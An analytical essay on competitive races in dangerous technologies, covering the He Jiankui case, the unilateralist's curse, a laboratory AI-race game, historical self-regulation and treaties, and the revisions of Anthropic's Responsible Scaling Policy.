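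In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It sentenced one colleague to two years and gave another a suspended sentence of 18 months. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases.

The offence was practising medicine without a licence, so the court did not have to find that the children were ill. For more dangerous technologies, it is essential that the law punish the risky act and not only the damage, because a large enough disaster may leave nobody able to pay compensation or collect it.

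A penalty also has to be larger if some reckless actors escape it. The penalty of 0.7 in the earlier example with L = 3 is enough only if every reckless actor is caught. If inspectors catch half of them, the penalty has to exceed 1.4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 7. Someone who wants fame is unusually easy to catch because he must eventually reveal what he did, whereas a clinic that edited embryos only for money could keep quiet.

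He Jiankui left prison in 2022. According to a *New York Times* interview retold in Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, he now lives at a government-backed research centre north of Beijing, in a spacious apartment provided by a sponsor he would not name. He is editing genes again, this time in mice. The authorities have taken his passport, but he does not apologise and considers himself merely ahead of his time. A scientist who cared enough about fame might find this outcome acceptable.

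No other gene-edited births seem to have come to light since the third child from his experiment. Others may have gone unreported, but his example did not start an open race. One likely reason is that laboratories that refused to edit embryos lost almost nothing to him, so none had to copy him to keep up. The scandal also contributed greatly to scientists' present hesitancy about heritable editing, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest*.

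Hunt reports that the law in 70 countries reflects the view that such editing is too dangerous. But research has continued within the rules. In two studies in 2026, researchers edited human embryos in the laboratory using a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA at a time. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the studies, had thought six years earlier that editing embryos was "a non-starter" but now thinks it may become possible as a treatment.

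### When one well-meaning person is wrong

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied enormously and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that each of N people can take some action alone, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that each acts if their own estimate of its value is above zero. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is really harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody does is:

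1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that somebody acts is 41% with five people and 88% with twenty. To keep that chance at 10% with twenty people, each of them could be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish, or even biased towards action, because the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and the most favourable of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth.

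The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If all twenty relied on the same study, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful act would stay at 10%. Rival developers read much of the same research, so the true figure for them probably lies between 10% and the formula's result.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This would help the two firms in the earlier example that estimated the hazard at 10% and 2%, since both would prefer pacing if they settled on the average. But people may not know who else is considering the same step, and they often still disagree after hearing all the evidence. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists must decide whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

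People can also correct for the problem without talking to one another. A person's decision to act matters only if everyone else has held back, and their restraint is evidence against acting. In one of the paper's examples, the possible actions are neutral on average, their true values typically differ from zero by about 1, and each person's estimate is typically off by the same amount. A person who alone could act should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, but they should clearly be more cautious when more people could have acted and haven't.

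The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". People might follow existing laws or hold a vote among everyone able to act. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards action, but it would not protect against that person's mistakes. Voting also reduces the risk of mistakes. If five people each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful act, a majority will favour it less than 1% of the time. If each decides alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do it. In 1974, American microbiologists decided collectively to pause some genetic engineering until they could agree on safety rules.

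But deferring to a group can also block something good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage independent action, and that adding a principle of deference would slow progress in general.

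This objection is strongest when most people share the same mistake. Suppose that each of five people has a 30% chance of recognising that an act is good. If they decide separately, at least one does it 83% of the time, but a majority supports it only 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a vote could include outsiders. In Ellsberg's case, a vote among the people who could leak the papers would have been a poor guide, since many had worked on the war.

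The weight of the objection depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether people could reverse it. Wrongly blocking a vaccine can cause many deaths, but people can reverse the decision later, whereas nobody can take back the release of a dangerous organism that spreads by itself. The post also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution. It argues that altruists are at most a minor factor there, because people already understand the harm. That may be true of weapons, but it is less convincing for AI, because developers disagree about whether the danger is large, small or imaginary.

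Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also applies to the reverse case, where any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone. If a good treaty takes effect only when all twenty governments ratify it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 88% of the time.

### Gambling from behind

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He still considered the weapon dangerous, but he feared Germany would build it first, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American bomb project, partly because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

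In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tried to study such behaviour with a laboratory game. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

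Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback that cost them everything they had earned in the game. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe every time, and half that for a player who chose it half the time. But only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so losers kept their money from the rounds no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

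The table gives the average payoff to one player in a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, an all-out race is a disaster for both players. But a single unsafe choice is very tempting at every level, because half a step is enough to win the whole prize and adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. This may be one reason the level of risk mattered less than the researchers expected.

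Before collecting any data, they had registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. In a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. (In that group, racing together pays slightly better than playing safe together, so it is not even clear that players should have avoided it.)

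The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. In the most detailed analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

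The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3 (a coefficient of −0.296 per step of lead). That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again than those behind. In the preregistered model, the effects of the rival's move and of position both narrowly miss significance.

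Even the firmer result has limits, most of which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. They did not assign a rival's previous move at random, so they cannot be sure that it caused the next choice. Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas the central worry about dangerous technologies is harm to others. The participants were also playing for a few pounds, with no directors, regulators or reputations to consider.

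*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI language models on the same game and on versions for three to five players. The models followed no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or changed their choices when the researchers presented the same game differently. The models' play is therefore poor evidence about how companies would behave.

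If fear of losing drives recklessness, sharing the prize should reduce it. Say the players in the experiment split the 100 units equally regardless of who finished ahead, but the leader still bore the risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, a single unsafe choice against a safe rival would then lower a player's average payoff from 59 to about 56, instead of raising it to 103. A leader can also slow down and let its rival catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Better information might have been enough for Rotblat, who acted on a mistaken belief about how close his rival was.

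Penalties are less reliable against a company that is far behind. If it will fail by staying behind but has a 20% chance of recovering by cutting corners, the threat of a fine after an accident does little to deter it, because it expects to go bankrupt anyway. Helping such a company also has a drawback, since a company that can count on a rescue has less reason to avoid falling behind.

### When one defector is enough

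A reckless actor threatens a whole society only if a single act can do great harm and the actor can carry it out. He Jiankui was capable, as many fertility laboratories probably were, but the direct harm he could do was limited to a few families. Nuclear weapons can do vast harm, but very few actors can build them. A government can meet both conditions, which is why the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was so dangerous. The Soviet Union ran it despite having signed a treaty banning such weapons. In 2000, Joy feared that new technologies would let small groups meet both conditions too.

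Training a frontier AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips, so few actors can do it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical settings produced by training), anyone with suitable computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. The number of people able to misuse it may then rise from a handful to many thousands. If 10,000 people each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

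Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the leading models in at least one dangerous skill. By October 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the capability, but only about four months after it offered models with it to the public. The gap may be larger or smaller in other skills.

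Defenders can use the time before an open-weight model matches a powerful new one. If software companies get access to the new model eight months earlier and need six months to repair the flaws it finds, they finish with two months to spare. If they need a year, they are exposed for four months. A lag is much less useful against a danger with no known defence, because it only postpones the moment when anyone can create it.

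The leaders could also use up this lag, like any other lead, by developing more slowly. The lag might shrink less quickly than they expect, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down.

How much harm a reckless developer can do while behind the leader depends on the main danger. If the main danger is that people lose control of the most capable system, a developer eight months behind adds little risk until it catches up. If the main danger is misuse, that developer matters as soon as its model can do serious damage, even if someone else has a better one.

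Penalties can't do much about misuse by thousands of anonymous users, many of them in other countries. The threat of penalties is more practical against developers who haven't yet published their models' weights, because developers are few and easy to find. But Bostrom and colleagues warn about decisions like publication, which any member of a group can make alone. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish, and the others cannot reverse it.

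## What happened in other dangerous technologies

Scientists, companies and governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, often while rivals stood to gain by ignoring the restraint. Six attempts since the 1970s help show whether caution can last. Scientists restrained themselves in two, industries did so in another two, and governments signed a treaty in the remaining two. The cases can be compared by what the participants gave up by being cautious, who could defect, who could detect it, what the penalty was, and whether caution held.

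### Scientists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common laboratory bacterium carrying the wrong genes might spread cancer, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg recommended a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments. The committee also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to draft guidelines, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

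Biologists widely accepted the voluntary moratorium, which lasted only about eight months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. For risky experiments, that meant sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the research it funded, so a scientist who ignored them could lose grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

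Caution put teams at a greater disadvantage once several were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again with an approved one. The next year a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it had no American laboratory secure enough for its experiment. The trip failed (Stephen Hall, *Invisible Frontiers*, 1987). The young company Genentech won the race by building the insulin gene chemically, a method subject to looser rules.

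The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. Scientists had used the time to test their fears. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. Researchers slowed down, learned something and then sped up, which is close to what advocates of a safe path want. But the historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial pressure and competition between countries also drove the relaxation. If she is right, the NIH might have relaxed the rules even if the evidence had been less reassuring.

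Biologists are now trying something similar with mirror life. Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, but organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check, recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought it was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

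Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal. Scientists and funders met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits. They disagree about steps such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help to produce new drugs, but it would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror bacterium.

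Researchers have given up very little so far by not making mirror life. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to sell, and chemists can make small mirror molecules for medicine without any mirror organism. The biologists who paused in 1974 also gave up only a few months, and the race to make insulin put their rules under much more pressure than the moratorium had. The restraint on mirror life has not yet faced that kind of competition.

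### Two industries after an accident

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at its plants. One of INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the industry had equated safety with complying with regulations.

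The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the nuclear power industry's position. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so careful utilities had good reason to worry about careless ones. In the terms of the earlier payoff tables, each company knew that its rivals' recklessness also threatened its own business.

About thirty years later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked. INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years, sending a team of about 20 for two weeks after two weeks of preparation. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They looked for weak management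 and bad habits as well as faulty equipment. INPO paid its staff industry salaries so that it could hire people who understood the plants.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The utilities' mutual insurer also charged less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight from elsewhere, and none ever left.

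Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much this pressure could achieve without a regulator. The National Commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. INPO's own account is less favorable to it. The account comes from a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO told the utility's leaders in December 1984 that performance was declining. After an inspection a year later, it gave the plant the lowest grade. In the autumn of 1986, it found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

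In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close because operators had been sleeping on shift. The utility had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, and they reported the sleeping to the NRC after the utility's managers failed to fix the problem. People interviewed later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. INPO had identified the bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings and peer pressure had not corrected it. The plant had kept running for about fifteen months after receiving the lowest grade.

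The shutdown cost the utility about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine, a record for the NRC, was only $1.25 million. INPO became more effective once the plant was closed. In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that merely reorganising the same managers would not work. Austin resigned in February 1988, soon after the criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

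American nuclear plants became safer over INPO's first three decades. Emergency shutdowns, for example, became much rarer. The National Commission gives INPO part of the credit, but every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. Stricter government rules and growing experience probably helped too.

The chemical industry offers a better test because many companies stayed outside its programme. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management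 practices, covering areas including pollution, accidents and transport.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme set management practices for companies but no targets for cutting pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and a board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

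King and Lenox used emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The sample included 130 of the programme's member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size in the same line of business. Accounting for size matters because members tended to be large, and a large plant can emit more than a small one even if its managers are more careful.

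Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. Larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name, were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale, about a ninth of the typical variation between yearly changes, and would rarely arise by chance alone.

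A stricter comparison, which looked at how the same company changed when it joined or left, put the difference at 0.070 but with much more uncertainty. The result is compatible with anything from a slowdown of about 0.15 to a gain of about 0.01. It therefore can't establish that the programme did harm, but it leaves little room for a benefit. (Few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison draws on a small part of the data.)

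The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. Membership could then have protected a dirty company from pressure to change. A more innocent explanation they offer is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

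Later research made the innocent explanation less likely. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join the programme and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme.

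The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that members had 1.3 serious accidents per 100 plants each year, 69% fewer than the 4.3 they would have had without the programme. This evidence is weaker because the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for who joined, and even then it is significant only at the 10% level. Without the correction, members had more accidents than non-members.

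If both results are right, the cost of caution explains the difference. Better management can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and a company that avoids them saves on insurance and liability. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may earn the company nothing. Members of the programme, who faced no penalties in either case, seem to have been careful where it saved them money.

Outside inspection did not obviously fix this. The industry had begun replacing its old codes by 2002 (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002), and from 2005 it required members to get certificates from independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification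 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. An auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution plan, but this does little if the plan can be modest and nobody punishes the company for failing to meet it.

INPO had advantages that the chemical association lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that it dealt with fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them. An American utility of the time usually had its own territory and prices set by the state, so it could spend more on safety without losing customers to a careless neighbour. INPO could also rely on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Antitrust law, by contrast, often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

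### Two treaties

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop almost entirely. Developing countries got ten extra years, and from the early 1990s richer countries paid for much of their switch to alternatives.

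For some countries, the cuts were worthwhile whatever others did. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) discusses a 1988 American government estimate that the original cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. The estimated benefit, mostly from preventing skin cancer, was about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if the other members acted too. These figures depend on debatable values for future lives, but even a benefit fifty times smaller would exceed the cost. This resembles the earlier payoff table with L = 12, in which caution is the better choice even against a reckless rival.

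Other countries had less to gain by joining, but the Montreal Protocol made it expensive for them to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying many products containing CFCs from them. Suppose staying out saves a country $100 million a year, but losing this trade with every other country would cost it $300 million a year. If the loss is proportional to the share of this trade that it does with members, the country does better to join once that share exceeds a third. Each country that joins therefore raises the cost of staying out for the rest. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures made joining attractive in this way. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

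Substitutes made the cuts much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Industry did not have to give up refrigeration or foam. (Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.)

The protocol later survived a serious breach. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used in foam, since 2006, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the global increase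 to eastern China. China's government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Companies had profited from cheating for several years, but they could not hide their emissions from air monitoring by others.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

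The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

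Fear of a rival may have contributed to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials had not believed the United States when it announced that it was giving up biological weapons. Without inspections, the United States had no easy way to convince them. Governments later negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

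The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it learned that the Soviet Union had secretly continued its own. It could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it still lost little by giving up biological ones. The United States stayed cautious, but this did not make the Soviet Union careful or protect the people of Sverdlovsk from the 1979 anthrax leak.

### The six cases side by side

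| Case | What caution cost | Who could defect | Who could see it | What punished it | Did caution hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Months of delay, then secure laboratories | Any capable laboratory; companies were outside the rules | Colleagues, funders and readers of published work | Loss of grants and reputation | Mostly, until the NIH relaxed the rules |
| American nuclear power | Staff, training and repairs, which customers largely paid for | Any of a few dozen utilities | INPO, the NRC, insurers and plant workers | Shutdown, higher premiums, lost jobs | Mostly, with a long lapse at Peach Bottom |
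| Responsible Care | New equipment to cut pollution; less to prevent accidents | Any member | Users of public emissions data, with effort | Almost nothing | Not for pollution; perhaps for accidents |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, because substitutes existed | Governments and chemical producers | Anyone measuring the air, after some years | Loss of trade; action by governments | Yes, apart from a breach that governments reversed |
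| Biological weapons | Little for the United States; more in Soviet eyes | Any government with the skills | Mainly insiders | Almost nothing | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union |
| Mirror life | Very little so far | A few laboratories now, probably more later | Colleagues and funders | Loss of funding and reputation | So far, without a hard test |

AI most resembles nuclear power and the chemical industry in having few major companies. A handful of developers lead the field, fewer than the 26 utilities whose chief executives INPO could gather in one room. They may also share the risk that a disaster at one brings strict rules for all. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and the utilities mostly did not. A developer that spends six months on safety can't count on a regulator to let it recover the cost.

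The private value of advanced AI is also much higher than that of a mirror bacterium or a biological weapon, which few people could sell. The nearest parallel is insulin, where commercial value emerged after scientists had agreed on the rules and soon put pressure on those rules. AI has no substitute like those that replaced CFCs. Narrow systems for tasks such as predicting the shape of proteins can provide some of the benefits, much as small mirror molecules do in medicine, but they can't replace a system able to do most human work for a company that wants one.

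Progress in AI is easier to hide than a gas in the atmosphere. Large data centres are visible, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a more dangerous model. This makes a data centre more like a Biopreparat laboratory, which could pass for a civilian one. The National Commission noticed a related difficulty when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas oil companies keep changing their technology and don't want rivals to inspect it. AI is closer to offshore drilling in both respects.

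### What recurs, and how much it proves

Caution broadly held in recombinant DNA, nuclear power and the protection of the ozone layer. In all three cases, breaches could be discovered, and somebody other than a competitor could punish them. The NIH could withdraw grants, the NRC could close a plant, and governments could cut off trade. Caution failed under Responsible Care and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no penalty that anyone was likely to use. The National Commission gives another example of this failure, in which American electric utilities resisted regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

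Caution also required little sacrifice in the three successes, because customers paid much of the cost, substitutes existed or the delay was short. This makes it hard to tell whether caution lasted because of the penalties or because it required so little. Caution that requires little sacrifice can sometimes last without penalties, as it did when the United States gave up biological weapons and perhaps when chemical companies prevented accidents. In none of the six cases did caution that required a large sacrifice last among close competitors without an outside penalty. The earlier models predict this too, but the cases add little independent evidence for it.

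One reason is selection. People may agree to restrain a technology mainly when they would lose little by doing so, and historians then count the agreement as a success. Suppose people try to restrain 100 technologies, and they would lose little in half the cases and a lot in the other half. If restraint holds in 80% of the low-loss cases and 10% of the high-loss ones, there are 45 successes, and 40 of them are low-loss cases. Someone who studied only the successes could easily conclude that restraint works, even though it fails 90% of the time when people have a lot to lose. Selection also happens within a case, since the dirtier chemical companies were the ones that joined Responsible Care.

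Some of today's apparent successes may also involve breaches that nobody has discovered. In 1978 a historian would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the anthrax leak had not yet happened and nobody had defected. In 2015 the Montreal Protocol would have looked free of major breaches, although illegal CFC-11 production was already well under way.

Six cases are also too few to isolate a cause. Mirror life has no outcome yet, which leaves five. Suppose a historian considers ten possible explanations, such as the presence of many companies or of a regulator. Even if none of them matters and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case, there is a 27% chance that at least one will match all five outcomes. If the historian allows one exception, the chance rises to 87%. The cases are better for showing that something can happen, such as a government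 cheating for years on a treaty it has signed, than for estimating how often it does.

Cases from other dangerous technologies offer especially little evidence about the situation AI developers say they face, in which a careful company may lose its position to a rival within months. The insulin race was the most similar case, and at least one team in it broke the rules.

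## What AI developers did when caution cost them

Between September 2023 and December 2026, AI developers promised caution, rewrote some of their promises, and several times held back work they could have sold or used, although no law required them to slow down. In the six older cases, caution that required a large sacrifice never lasted among close competitors without an outside penalty. The AI developers' record is a new test of that pattern.

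### A promise to pause

Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and release. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, no AI company had published such a framework before.

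The promise had an exception from the start. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although the condition was in a footnote.

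Anthropic did keep an expensive part of the policy. In May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that its newest models added little to the risk of biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards without proof that they were necessary.

Anthropic loosened several rules at about the time they began to matter. In 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it decided that their security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the change would hardly affect the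 risk. These reasons may be sound, and other revisions added requirements, such as a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic could change its rules without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but divided its future plans into a list of measures it will take whatever its rivals do and a list of measures the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The industry list now includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model.

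Anthropic called this a collective action problem, one that no participant can solve alone, and wrote that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It said the situation it feared, pausing alone while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The promise had therefore never required a pause when Anthropic withdrew it.

The thresholds also turned out to be vague. Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. These results meant it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

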